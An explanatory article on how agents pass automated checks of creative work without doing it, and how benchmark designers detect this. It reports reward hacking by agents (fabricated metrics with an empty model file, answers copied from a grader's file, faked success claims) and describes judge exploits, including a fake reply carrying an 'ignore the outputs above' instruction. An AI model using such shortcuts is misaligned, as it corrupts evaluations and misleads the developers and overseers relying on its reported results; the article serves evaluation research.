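# Shortcuts that pass automated checks on creative tasks, and how benchmark designers guard against them

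## How programs check creative work, and what counts as a shortcut

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, issuing a command, reading the result and issuing another until it has something to submit. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. One run can produce hundreds of results, so a program usually grades them. A shortcut is a way to pass that program's checks without doing the work the task's designers intended. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and to train them, so an unnoticed shortcut distorts the comparison, and training can reinforce it in the next model.

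A model operates a computer through a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. *Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026), a benchmark of 56 video-editing jobs, therefore defines an agent as a model running in a harness. The artifact is whatever the agent delivers for grading, such as a video, an edited photo, a game or a change to some code. The verifier, or checker, is the program that inspects the artifact and returns a pass, a fail or a score. A trace is the log of the agent's commands, tool outputs and messages during the run.

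*MMTB* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) packages 105 audio and video tasks in a typical way. Each task has an instruction, a workspace with the media files, a set of permitted tools, a required path and format for the result, and an evaluator. The evaluator scores the result between 0 and 1, and the task counts as solved if the score reaches a threshold fixed for that task. The score depends only on the final state of the workspace, not on the steps the agent took, so agents can work in their own way. Two agents with identical files therefore get identical scores, even if one edited the footage and the other found the finished file somewhere.

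### One brief and four submissions

Suppose a kettle company wants a 60-second product video. The agent gets raw footage, a recorded voice-over and a written brief. Under the brief, it must use the voice-over, show the kettle in use, and deliver a full-HD video file that the company can publish as an advertisement. Four submissions come back.

- **A** is a black picture with a silent soundtrack, exactly 60 seconds long.
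- **B** repeats one ten-second shot of the kettle six times under the voice-over.
- **C** puts suitable footage in a sensible order and has no technical fault, but it is dull, and the company would not publish it.
- **D** is a good edit at 23.976 frames per second. The brief does not mention frame rate, but the checker's author worked from a sample video at 24 and wrote the checker to expect 24.

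Over a minute, the two frame rates differ by one or two frames, which no viewer would notice. Both rates are ordinary, since the deliverables in Timeline-Bench run at 23.976, 24 or 25 frames per second. A checker that reads only file type, length, resolution and frame rate will still pass A, B and C and reject D.

Better programming would fix the frame rate. The rest is harder, because a video has no single correct answer. When an agent says it has booked a flight, a program can check the database for the reservation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses this example to separate the outcome of a run from the agent's statement about it. No such record exists for a good advertisement. Gupta and colleagues point out that many different edits satisfy the same brief, so tests of the brief's requirements are necessary but cannot establish quality. A program also cannot judge the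 agent's video by comparing it frame by frame with a reference, a known good result hidden from the agent, because an equally good edit might share almost no frames with the reference.

Human judgments are also imprecise. Gupta and colleagues had 43 professional editors compare agents' videos with reference edits, without telling them which was which. On a scale from 0 (agreement no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), single judgments scored 0.10. Averages over many videos were much more consistent, so editors can rank agents fairly reliably even when they disagree about a particular video.

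The properties that a program reads most easily turn out to separate almost nobody. Of the 863 videos that agents delivered in Timeline-Bench, 6 failed a test of whether the file existed and had the right video stream, length and audio stream. Yet only 125 of the 896 runs passed every test, including one of quality. The benchmark's own test material makes the same point: each task comes with a deliberately crude video, a few supplied shots joined or looped to the right length over a supplied audio track, which meets the delivery specification. That is very nearly submission B. (Further tests, of content, exist to reject such things.)

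### False accepts and false rejects

Let G be the set of outputs that fulfil the task and V the set that the verifier accepts. Ideally the two sets are the same. An output in V but not in G is a false accept, and an output in G but not in V is a false reject. Submissions A, B and C are false accepts and D is a false reject, but C would belong in G if the company had asked only for a rough assembly.

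Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish outcome validity, which means that a positive result really indicates success, from task validity, which means that a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the ability under test. Their example of a task validity problem is a set of airline tasks in the benchmark τ-bench, some of which are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should recognise the problem and refuse. An agent that returned empty responses also left the ticket unchanged, and it scored 38%, more than an agent built on the model GPT-4o. Even a perfectly accurate comparison of end states would have rewarded this agent, which needed no knowledge of ticketing.

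Both kinds of error are common outside creative work. On one set of tool-use tasks in *Veritas* (2026), the official verifier caught on average 53% of near-misses, such as a run with one required step left out or one value off by one. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that verifiers were more likely to reject valid work than to accept invalid work. They asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks, then ran those verifiers on hidden test cases: reference solutions, valid alternatives, ordinary errors and deliberate attacks. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid work but accepted only between 21% and 70% of the valid work. Most of the false rejects they analysed came from verifiers that accepted nothing for their task, and therefore also rejected every attack.

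In several cases the models had tested their verifiers only on solutions that shared the verifiers' mistaken assumptions. Submission D fails for the same reason, because a checker tested on a single 24-frame sample will seem to work. Anthropic describes a similar fault in the benchmark Terminal-Bench, where a task could require a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location.

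### What the errors do to a score

If 40 of 100 outputs fulfil the task, a verifier that passes all 40 and also 20% of the 60 failures lets through 12 bad outputs. The reported success rate is then 52%, and almost a quarter of the passes are wrong. The same verifier inflates the scores of weaker agents more. If only 10 of 100 outputs are good, it lets through 18 bad ones, so the reported rate is 28% and most of the passes are wrong.

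In general, let s be the true success rate, a the share of good work that the verifier accepts and b the share of failures that it accepts. The reported rate r is then

r = a·s + b·(1 − s).

With a = 1, b = 0.20 and s = 0.40, this gives 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52. False rejects lower a, which can hide the effect of false accepts. If the verifier also rejects a quarter of the good work, it passes 30 good outputs and 12 bad ones out of 100. The reported 42% is close to the true 40%, although 22 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

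*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this relationship to model judges, which are language or vision-language models that grade artifacts. Anyone who knows a and b can turn it around and recover the true rate:

s = (r − b) / (a − b).

For the first example, (0.52 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) gives back 0.40. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. An evaluator estimates a and b from a sample with known correct labels. The correction cannot be used if a equals b, because the verdict then carries no information.

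The value of b depends on how attempts fail, so an estimate from honest but clumsy attempts may not hold for an agent that has learned what the verifier measures. If every failed attempt at the kettle video were a black file of the right length, a format checker would accept all of them. Its b would be 1, and the reported success rate would be 100%.

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Computer scientists repeatedly met the same problem. In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures to reach a target, expecting them to walk or crawl, but got tall, rigid ones that fell onto it. *Concrete Problems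 in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls the problem reward hacking and lists it as one of five practical research problems. It gives the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. The paper includes Goodhart's law and tampering with the mechanism that computes the reward among the sources of the problem. The term now covers agents that raise a measured score in ways that defeat the purpose of the measure, whether or not they are being trained.

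### Four kinds of shortcut

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts such behaviour into six categories. For delivered artifacts, four broader categories are more convenient, because each kind exploits a different gap.

**Format-only output** has the required file type, structure or reported values but lacks the required content. Submission A is a simple example. Thaman describes a more deliberate one, from a task to build and evaluate a machine-learning model in five steps. The submission checker looked for three performance figures in a report and for a model file. An agent running DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, inferred that it never loaded the model, made up plausible figures and saved an empty file. The submission passed every automated check, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it.

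A submission can **satisfy a weak stand-in for the goal** by using real material and having some measurable property that normally accompanies good work. Submission B has a moving picture, the right voice-over and the right length. A verifier might reasonably check for all of these, because good product videos have them too. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker example from Terminal-Bench. An agent that had learned the first six characters of the correct answer matched them instead of calculating the answer properly. It used an invented constant that happened to produce a result beginning with those characters.

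**Copying an answer** differs from both of these because the artifact may be excellent. An agent that found the kettle company's finished advertisement online and re-encoded it would deliver a file that belongs in G, but inspecting that file alone could not show that the agent can edit. The task would then lack what Zhu and colleagues call task validity, because success would not be evidence of the ability being tested. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to pick matching records out of a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls without a shortcut. A run with OpenAI's model o3 took two tool calls to list the task directory, find a grader's file containing the answers, and copy them.

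**A grader exploit** alters the grading process or feeds it false information. The agent might overwrite the test script, or replace the tool that measures a video's length with one that always returns 60 seconds. Because the exploit changes the test's result, the artifact hardly matters, and a stricter test of picture and sound would not help.

A single run can combine several of these shortcuts, and the categories overlap. Thaman classifies the empty model as a case of skipped steps because the agent faked the outputs of steps it had skipped.

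### Honest failure and legitimate efficiency

Submission C involves no shortcut. The agent did the work, but the result is mediocre, and if the verifier passes it, the error is in the verifier alone. Timeline-Bench suggests that most failures in video editing are of this kind, since 562 of 771 unsuccessful runs passed every test except the one for quality. An evaluator who called all of these runs shortcuts would be treating mediocre editing as evasion.

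Even for B, the file alone does not show whether the agent took a shortcut. An agent might loop one shot because the rest of the footage would not open, and say so when it submits the video, which would be an honest failure. Another agent might loop the same shot after reading the checker's code and report a finished advertisement. Telling the two apart requires the trace. The closing message is a poor substitute, since agents in Timeline-Bench claimed full success in 93% of runs.

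Luo and colleagues divide passing runs into three classes. A pass is legitimate if the solution reflects the intended ability, and unearned if it does not. An unearned pass becomes a violation only with evidence of a concrete mechanism, a deliberate choice to use it, and relevance to the grade. One agent wrote all seven tests that a task asked for, and they all ran, but it put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. That pass was classed as unearned but not as a violation. Another agent received only the opening words of a web page, then claimed to have verified an item's place in the list below. This was not classed as a violation either, which seems lenient, because the agent had skipped the checking it claimed to have done. The pass is therefore a shortcut under any definition that ignores intent. Intent is also difficult to establish. When two of the authors labelled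 39 runs independently, they agreed on the three-way classification in 31.

A related choice is whether to count acts or results. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts acts, so an agent that copies expected outputs from a test file has hacked the reward, however good its code is. Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately, so one run can be positive on both. Separate scores are more informative for creative work, because under a single score a copied advertisement would be wrongly counted as either a success or a bad video.

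An agent can save effort without taking a shortcut, for example by cutting the kettle video with a script instead of an editing application, or by using speech recognition to navigate the voice-over. Heo and colleagues allow such tools because they reflect realistic media work. The briefs in Timeline-Bench let agents search the web for technical documentation but forbid them to retrieve finished edits, so agents can look up how to make a cut but have to make the cuts themselves. When a brief doesn't specify what is allowed, evaluators can disagree about a workaround. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 once solved a flight-booking problem through a loophole in the airline's policy, which was graded as a failure, although Anthropic considered the result better for the user than the expected one.

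## Hand-made outputs that pass program checks without the work

The most direct way to test a checker is to build something worthless and submit it. A researcher writes a hollow program, or an agent that does nothing, and runs the official checks on it. One pass is enough to prove that the checker has a hole, because the set V of accepted outputs then contains something outside G. It gives no information about how often agents use the hole. The false-accept rate b is an average over the failed attempts that agents really hand in, and a researcher's probe is not one of them. If no agent ever submits anything similar, the hole does not distort a single score. (A rejected probe proves even less, since a different hollow file might have passed.)

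### A game that exists only in its own reports

Generated games are awkward to test because every agent writes its game differently. One program might store the player's position as two numbers and another as a cell in a grid, so a fixed test would not know where to look. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GameASG-Bench*, deal with this for 47 browser games by making the agent supply the access itself. Alongside the game, the agent has to write four functions that the tests can call:

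- `reset` returns the game to its start.
- `loadScenario` puts the game into a documented situation, for example one move before the end.
- `input` performs an action that a player could perform.
- `getSnapshot` returns a summary of the current state as data.

A typical test loads a scenario, performs an action, takes a snapshot and compares it with the expected result. One set of tests can therefore cover very different programs and reach situations that would take a human tester a long session. The weakness is that the agent writes both the game and the functions that report on it. Zhang and colleagues require these functions to work on the same state that drives the visible game, and note that an evaluator must check the reported state against what happens in the browser.

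Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development*, tried to pass the tests without building the game. For the fast-food-tycoon task, they wrote a 219-line program that draws ten fixed coloured blocks and a moving bar. The screen shows no player, food, counter or customers, and the restaurant exists only in the states that the program returns to the tests. The program passed all 20 checks, while a normal 803-line game that an agent had generated for the same task passed 19.

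Most of the checks for this task read reported states. To test movement, a check compares the player's coordinates before and after a command. In a real game those coordinates also determine where the figure appears on the screen, so a change in them is good evidence of movement. In the shell they have no effect on what is drawn. The image checks test only that a screenshot is not blank, which the blocks satisfy, and that it changes over time, which the bar satisfies. No check compares the picture with the snapshot, so nothing enforces the rule that the two must agree.

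The shell had to return the right states in the right order, so the 20 passes do confirm some working bookkeeping, and Mao and colleagues accept that the tests verify the properties they directly measure. They could see the check code when they wrote the shell, whereas the three task documents that Zhang and colleagues make available to the agent do not include it. One of those documents does list the scenarios, actions and snapshot fields, which would give an agent much of what it needs to build a similar shell. Mao and colleagues present the shell as a counterexample and do not estimate how common the problem is.

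Their own system improves games in rounds. After the last round, viewers rated the games higher for overall quality (3.67 out of 5, up from 3.27), but the share of GameASG-Bench tasks that passed every required check stayed at 57.4%. This led them to test whether the benchmark was insensitive to appearance. They took two finished games and made three altered versions of each, leaving the logic and the reported states alone. The first version reduced the colours to six greys and removed the shadows, the second flipped the display left to right, and the third covered the middle of the play area. All six altered versions got the same result as the originals on every check. A player would certainly notice a covered play area, so at least for these two games the score contains almost no information about the picture.

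Playing the same two games turned up 19 problems that the checks had missed. In fast-food-tycoon, a rounding error in every frame kept the vault balance from growing, but the check required only that the balance not be negative. Another check collected food with a test-only movement command, so it missed that ordinary players could not pick up food that appeared out of reach of the grill. In a cleaning game, foam hid the object being cleaned, but the check passed because a cleanliness value changed. These faults were unintentional, but they passed for much the same reason as the shell.

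A game's own output can even exempt it from a test. Each check returns a pass, a fail or "not applicable", and the calculation excludes "not applicable" results. In three tasks that Mao and colleagues examined, whether a required check applies depends on what the game reports. One game's economy check becomes not applicable if the game reports that its shop scenario cannot load. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their software does not prevent this for required checks. A game with a broken shop can therefore avoid a penalty, while a game with a working shop that has one bug fails the check.

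Some of the benchmark's checks are harder to satisfy because they send real mouse and touch events instead of calling `input`. They caught a restaurant game by OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra that had passed the source and startup checks, but in which dragging with the mouse did not serve any customers. A shell could still pass checks that use real input if it listened for the drag and updated its numbers while drawing only blocks. Before release, Zhang and colleagues also ran the checks on one known good game per task. All 47 passed, which is evidence that the checks don't wrongly reject good games but doesn't show whether they accept bad ones.

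### An agent that does nothing

Mao and colleagues had to know something about the checks to write their shell, but Zhu and colleagues needed no such knowledge for the idle agent described above. They ran it on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and changes records where company policy allows it. The idle agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

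An agent that does nothing can pass some τ-bench tasks because the benchmark compares database states. The final database must match the expected one and, in some tasks only, the agent's replies must contain required text. When the agent should refuse a request, the expected final database is identical to the initial one. If the task also has no required text, an agent that leaves the database unchanged meets both conditions without reading the request.

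Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs the whole database. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the required text is stored in the database and can be as short as the digit 4. The check searches for the text anywhere in the reply, so the agent passes these tasks by printing everything. It also passed the tasks that can be passed by doing nothing, for a total of 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

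Repeating the test does not expose either agent. One of τ-bench's measures counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all of k attempts. This is meant to reveal unreliable agents, whose scores fall as k grows. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so its score stays at 38% for any k.

Some real models scored below that level. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 airline tasks with the same harness. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54%, but GPT-5 at medium effort solved 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. These models are all from 2025, so little can be inferred about current ones. The results still show how misleading a table of scores can be without a do-nothing row. An agent that tries to help can fail an impossible task by making a change it should have refused, a mistake an idle agent cannot make.

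Because this probe covers a whole set of tasks, it supports a stronger conclusion than the game shell. If 38% of the 50 airline tasks give credit for inaction, that is 19 tasks, and any airline score has to be compared with that baseline. The probe does not show how many of a real agent's passes were earned without doing the work. The model that scored 54% may have looked up every ticket and refused for the right reason. The 38% rate is also not typical of other benchmarks. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, an idle agent passed 4.4% of tasks because a model judge accepted an empty reply to questions labelled as having no answer.

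It is hard to tell whether anyone has fixed this, although many individual τ-bench tasks have changed. A corrected version called τ-Bench Verified was in use by December 2025, and *SABER* (2025) reports results on it. In March 2026 Sierra, the benchmark's developer, released a new version. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes corrections to expected actions, clearer tasks and tighter evaluation criteria, and many of these changes were based on an audit by Amazon. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. Researchers at Princeton removed tasks instead, and their *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline set lists 26 of the original 50.

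These repairs mainly concern wrong answer keys and unclear instructions. Sierra does not mention the do-nothing pass or give a do-nothing score for the corrected tasks, and Princeton does not include it among its examples of reasons for excluding a task. The grading rule also looks much the same as before. *MAD-OPD* describes success as an exact match of the final database. *Divergent Paths* (2026), an October paper that uses the benchmark's second version, adds the required communications, which were already part of the original rule. Under that rule, an idle agent fails a refusal task only if the task now requires some text in the reply, so it may well still pass refusal tasks that require none. Running the idle agent on the current tasks would settle the question and take little effort.

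### Code with the right words in it

A program can check code by searching it for words that a working version would contain. In *CreativeGame*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate browser games and observed that the code often passed such keyword checks but did not run. A browser game normally redraws itself with `requestAnimationFrame`, which schedules a single new frame, so the game has to call it again within each frame to keep moving. Code that calls it only once, or that defines a game loop but never starts it, contains all the expected words but produces a frozen or empty picture. Ma and colleagues also list failures such as unbalanced brackets, a missing drawing surface and attempts to use parts of the page before the page has loaded.

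Ma and colleagues observed this during ordinary generation, not in a deliberate probe, and they give no rate for it. It is therefore weaker evidence than the game shell about any particular checker, but it shows that a keyword search can pass broken work even when nobody is trying to cheat.

Ma and colleagues replaced the keyword search with two better tests. An analyser makes nine checks on the source code in under ten milliseconds, including whether the code really calls the game loop and whether the loop calls itself again. An optional second test opens the game in a browser, sends some basic input, and accepts the game if something appears on the canvas and the browser logs no errors. A game that fails has its reward halved. They argue that a model cannot exploit this signal, because it comes from executing the code. That seems too strong, because when no browser is available, the system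 falls back on the analyser, which only reads the source. Even with a browser, the test rules out programs that crash but might still accept one like the game shell, which ran in a browser and put moving shapes on the screen without containing the game.

GameASG-Bench also uses keyword checks, as a first layer before its browser tests. Of its 336 source checks, 288 search for a text pattern, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a match may be inside a comment, where it has no effect on the game. The results suggest that the source checks measure little. Across nine combinations of model and harness, the average pass rate on these checks ranged from 97.7% to 99.6%, while the share of tasks that passed every required check ranged from 14.9% to 55.3%. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest success rate but still passed 98.3% of the source checks. This is harmless as long as the browser tests follow and nobody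 reports the source checks as a measure of quality.

Zhu and colleagues found that a keyword check did distort a result in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack deliberately vulnerable websites. One type of attack extracts information from a database by making it pause when a guess is correct and timing the response. The grader checked for a successful attack by searching the database's log for the pause command, `SLEEP`. The log could contain the word even if the database never ran the command, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. They report that this check led the benchmark to overestimate performance by 32.5%.

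### A change in the right direction

If a client wants more contrast in a photo, a program can measure the contrast before and after the edit and confirm that it went up. In *GoldiBench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) read the evaluators of several benchmarks for editing software and found such checks in OSWorld, a widely used collection of desktop tasks. For image tasks that require an increase or a decrease, OSWorld checks only the direction of the change, so an edit too slight for the client to notice can pass.

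Few tasks are affected, so the effect on published scores is limited, but it is clearly upward. OSWorld has 26 tasks for the image editor GIMP. Among those that leave the amount of change open, two or three check only its direction. Five others compare the result with a reference. Averaged over 94 agents, the success rate on GIMP edits that name no tool was 39%. Yang and colleagues treat the scores on tasks with an open amount as upper bounds because of the direction-only checks.

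Yang and colleagues did not submit poor edits to the OSWorld checks, so the evidence for this weakness comes from reading the code. In their own benchmark, each of the 500 tasks has a hidden edit that produces a known target image, and they replayed these edits at different strengths. At half strength the picture moves towards the target but stops well short of it, and at one and a half times the strength it overshoots. A check that tests only the direction of the change cannot distinguish these edits from the correct one. Their comparison with the target rejected every edit at both strengths and accepted nearly all of those within 10% of the right strength. This result is partly built in, because they had discarded any candidate task on which half strength was good enough.

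The same audit found a problem similar to the one in τ-bench. In 9 of the 26 GIMP tasks, the request is impossible and the evaluator checks only that the agent refuses it. An agent that refused every GIMP request without opening the program would therefore score 9 out of 26, or about 35%.

### Writing that meets a count

A program can count the words in a paragraph, but it cannot easily tell whether the paragraph is well written. IFEval, which Google researchers released in 2023, tests models on instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least a given number of words, using a keyword a given number of times, avoiding commas, or answering in lower case. IFBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, adds less familiar constraints that a program can also verify.

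Suppose the kettle company asks for a product description of at least 150 words that uses the word "kettle" at least three times and contains no commas. The word "kettle" repeated 150 times meets all three conditions. This example follows from the rules alone, so it is not evidence that models write this way. The benchmarks measure whether a model follows precise instructions, so a pass is the correct result for every instruction the program checks. The pass becomes a false accept when someone reads the score as a measure of writing quality or uses the count as the only reward for a writing task.

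In all these cases the program checked only something that usually accompanies the content: a report by the game, an unchanged database, a word in the source, the sign of a difference, or a count. These are easy to check because the program does not have to recognise a restaurant, a justified refusal or a readable sentence. Recognising those things requires something that can look at a picture or read a text, which is the usual argument for a model judge.

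## Model judges tested with outputs known to be wrong

A model judge takes a picture, a request such as "make it warmer" and sometimes a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. Nobody has to work out in advance which pixels should change. This suits creative work because clients describe the look they want and leave the method to the editor. When Yang and colleagues sampled posts from two online communities where people ask for photo edits, at least 99% of the requests named no tool.

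Fixed scripts also reject good work that the script writers did not foresee. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and found that the agent had done the task in 10.7% of them. Some newer benchmarks have therefore added model judges, but the paper points out that each judge is another measuring instrument that needs validating.

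A researcher can validate a judge by taking good results, making copies with a known fault, submitting both to the judge and counting the wrong verdicts. The share of good results that pass estimates a, and the share of faulty copies that pass estimates b for that fault. As with the hollow game, the researcher chooses the fault, so agents' own failures may be easier or harder to spot.

### Edits at half and triple strength

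*PSBench* is a benchmark of 600 editing tasks in Adobe Photoshop, at three levels of difficulty. Its judge compares the original photo with the agent's result and checks the visible requirements in a rubric for that task. Each task's author also made a good result, but the judge never receives it.

Yang and colleagues used these hidden results to test the judge. For each of 60 tasks, they made versions with half and three times the intended change, and added the opposite edit, a naive edit of the whole picture, and the untouched original. Five open vision-language models scored every version three times, using PSBench's own prompt. Overall, the models passed 84% of the correct results, 55% of the half-strength edits and 58% of the triple-strength edits. The table splits these pass rates by whether the instruction gave the exact command and values or left something open.

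| Version submitted | Passed, exact instruction | Passed, vague instruction | Passed, judge given the reference | Passed by colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 82% | 86% | 91% | 100% |
| Half strength | 45% | 64% | 22% | 18% |
| Triple strength | 52% | 63% | 20% | 5% |
| Opposite edit | 25% | 26% | 5% | 2% |
| Naive edit | 42% | 32% | 22% | 22% |
| Untouched original | 3% | 8% | 1% | 5% |

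The last column shows the results of a simple program that has access to the reference. The program passes a version if its average colour difference from the reference is at most 3, measured with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look to a person.

Some of the 64% of half-strength edits that the judges passed may have been acceptable, since a client who asked only for a warmer photo might be happy with half the warmth that the task's author chose. That doesn't justify passing 45% when the instructions were exact, and it certainly doesn't justify passing the opposite edits. The judges rarely passed an untouched photo, so they could usually tell that something had changed, but they were much worse at telling how much.

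These error rates would badly distort a benchmark. Suppose 40 of 100 edits are correct and the other 60 stop at half strength. If the judge passes 84% of the correct edits (a = 0.84) and 55% of the half-strength ones (b = 0.55), the reported success rate is 0.84 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60, or 67%, instead of 40%. An agent that always stopped at half strength would score 55%. The Rogan–Gladen correction could in principle recover the true rate, but it divides by a − b, which is only 0.29 here, so a 3-point error in the reported rate becomes an error of about 10 points in the corrected one.

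Some of the spoiled versions were rather artificial. One task was to flip a photo vertically, an edit that has no natural strength. Tripling the edit's strength destroyed the colours, yet the judges still passed the result in 13 of 15 judgements. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 56 tasks in darktable, a photo-processing program, and used the program itself to render each edit at half strength. Two judges passed 76% of these renders. When the instruction stated the exact settings, one of the two, GLM-5.3, passed 98% of both the half-strength renders and the correct ones, so its verdicts gave no information about the strength of the edit.

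### What changes when the judge has the reference

In a further run, two of the five models also received the correct result, with an instruction to judge the edit's strength against it. The pass rate fell to 22% for half-strength edits and 20% for triple-strength ones, while 91% of the correct results still passed. Seeing the correct result probably explains most of this improvement, but the changed prompt and the absence of three judges may also have contributed. Qwen3.5 passed 6–8% of the wrong-strength edits, while GLM-5.3 passed 34–36%.

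Yang and colleagues then used their own tasks, which cover five editing programs, to give stronger models a similar test. Each judge received the original, the target and a candidate. Of the 348 candidates, 160 matched the target exactly or were within about 10% of the right strength. The other 188 were wrong because they were at half or one and a half times the right strength, or were missing one step. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each misjudged 14% of the candidates.

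That figure makes both models look better at catching wrong candidates than they were, because nearly half of the candidates were good and the models accepted almost all of those. Nearly all their mistakes were accepting wrong candidates, which they did about a quarter of the time. GPT-6.1 accepted 45% of the edits at one and a half times the strength, against 21% for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 accepted more of the edits with a missing step (37% against 24%). Of the open judges, Qwen3.5-397B accepted about half of the wrong candidates and GLM-5.3 about three quarters.

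The only human rater so far judged 80% of the same candidates correctly and rejected a fifth of the exact matches. On a larger set of 913 pairs, including borderline edits and real agent outputs, GPT-6.1 agreed with the rater on 75%, Opus 5.5 on 72% and the benchmark's pixel metric on 73%. The metric's perfect score on the 348 known-answer candidates follows from the choice of tasks. Agreement with a person is therefore the fairer comparison, and GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 do about as well on it as the metric. Of the agent outputs far from the target, the rater accepted 2%, the two closed models 1–6%, and the open ones 11–43%.

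Model judges can be used where pixel metrics can't, because a pixel metric needs a target image and most creative briefs don't have one. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests image generators that must combine several reference pictures, a task with many acceptable results. Five annotators answered 5,924 yes-or-no checklist questions about 800 generated images, and three proprietary model judges each matched the majority answer on about 85% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.62 and 0.64. The annotators agreed with one another more closely, at 0.88 on a similar scale.

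### A picture made without Photoshop

PSBench is meant to test whether an agent can operate Photoshop. Yang and colleagues gave its 600 tasks to Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an image model that draws a new picture from a photo and an instruction and never opened Photoshop. They had Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.3 score the pictures using the PSBench prompt.

On the hard tasks, the two judges passed 96% and 86% of the pictures from a system that could not use Photoshop, close to the 97% and 93% they gave the authors' own results. Agent S3, the best agent in PSBench's published results, succeeded on 18.09% of the hard tasks, though the comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues chose their own judge models. An evaluator who trusted the judges' scores would conclude that the system was far better at using Photoshop than Agent S3.

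The image model did worse on easier tasks. It passed 64–76% of the easy ones and 47–62% of the medium ones, probably because of how the tasks are worded. More than half of the easy tasks state the command and its values, so they have a precise result, which an image model does not reproduce reliably. Nearly all of the hard tasks describe a look and name no tool. They are hard because an agent has to navigate many menus, which the image model does not have to do.

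A client might well be satisfied with some of these images, as with the copied kettle advertisement, so the problem is mainly task validity.

PSBench's judge cannot tell a redrawn picture from a real edit when both look equally right. It receives only the original, the result and a list of visible requirements. Both pictures meet the list, and a more capable judge would have no more evidence to use. Comparing the result with the original doesn't help much, because almost everything may change for a request like "give this a cinematic look". A reference would help, since a redrawn picture tends to differ from the edit in small details such as a face or the texture of a wall, but a sufficiently close redrawing would still pass. The saved project and its layers record how the picture was made, so Yang and colleagues score their own tasks by re-rendering the project.

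A judge could also inspect such evidence itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 516 runs with human-checked labels to compare judges that only read the record of a run with judges that could also use tools to search the web or examine the files, databases and documents the agent had left behind. Tools raised the F1 score by an average of 0.13, but only to 0.72 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of successful runs that it passes. None of the tasks involved photo or video editing, so it is not known whether access to a Photoshop project would improve a judge as much.

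### Constant and near-empty answers

In 2024, several popular chat benchmarks used GPT-4 as the judge. In one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge sees two replies to each of 805 instructions, one from the model under test and one from a reference model, and picks the better one. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) fooled judges of this kind with "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction.

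Null models that always replied "Pick me!" or praised their own quality won less than 1% of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues then wrote a reply that imitated the format of the judge's prompt. It contained a command to ignore the outputs above, followed by a fake instruction to output nothing and two fake empty replies. The judge then compared the fake replies instead of the real ones. Because they were identical, it tended to choose the first, and the layout made that choice count as a win for the null model.

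This fake reply won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark adjusted for length. Adding a nonsense string found by automated search raised that to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. The length adjustment, meant to stop long-winded answers from gaining an advantage, helped this short reply by raising its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. The same method scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, both slightly above the best real models. These are all grader exploits because the text gives the judge false information about what it is comparing.

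Zheng and colleagues tested two defences, and neither was enough. The first was to keep the judge's real prompt template secret and publish only reworded versions. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, a reply tuned on the reworded templates still had a 92.1% win rate on the real one. The second was to filter out text to which a language model assigns low probability. They set the threshold high enough to admit all of the reference model's normal replies, and the fake template, which is mostly ordinary text, also passed.

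A year later, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler weakness by accident. They were training a model using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, which received each question, its correct answer and the model's reply. Training collapsed, and the model began to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

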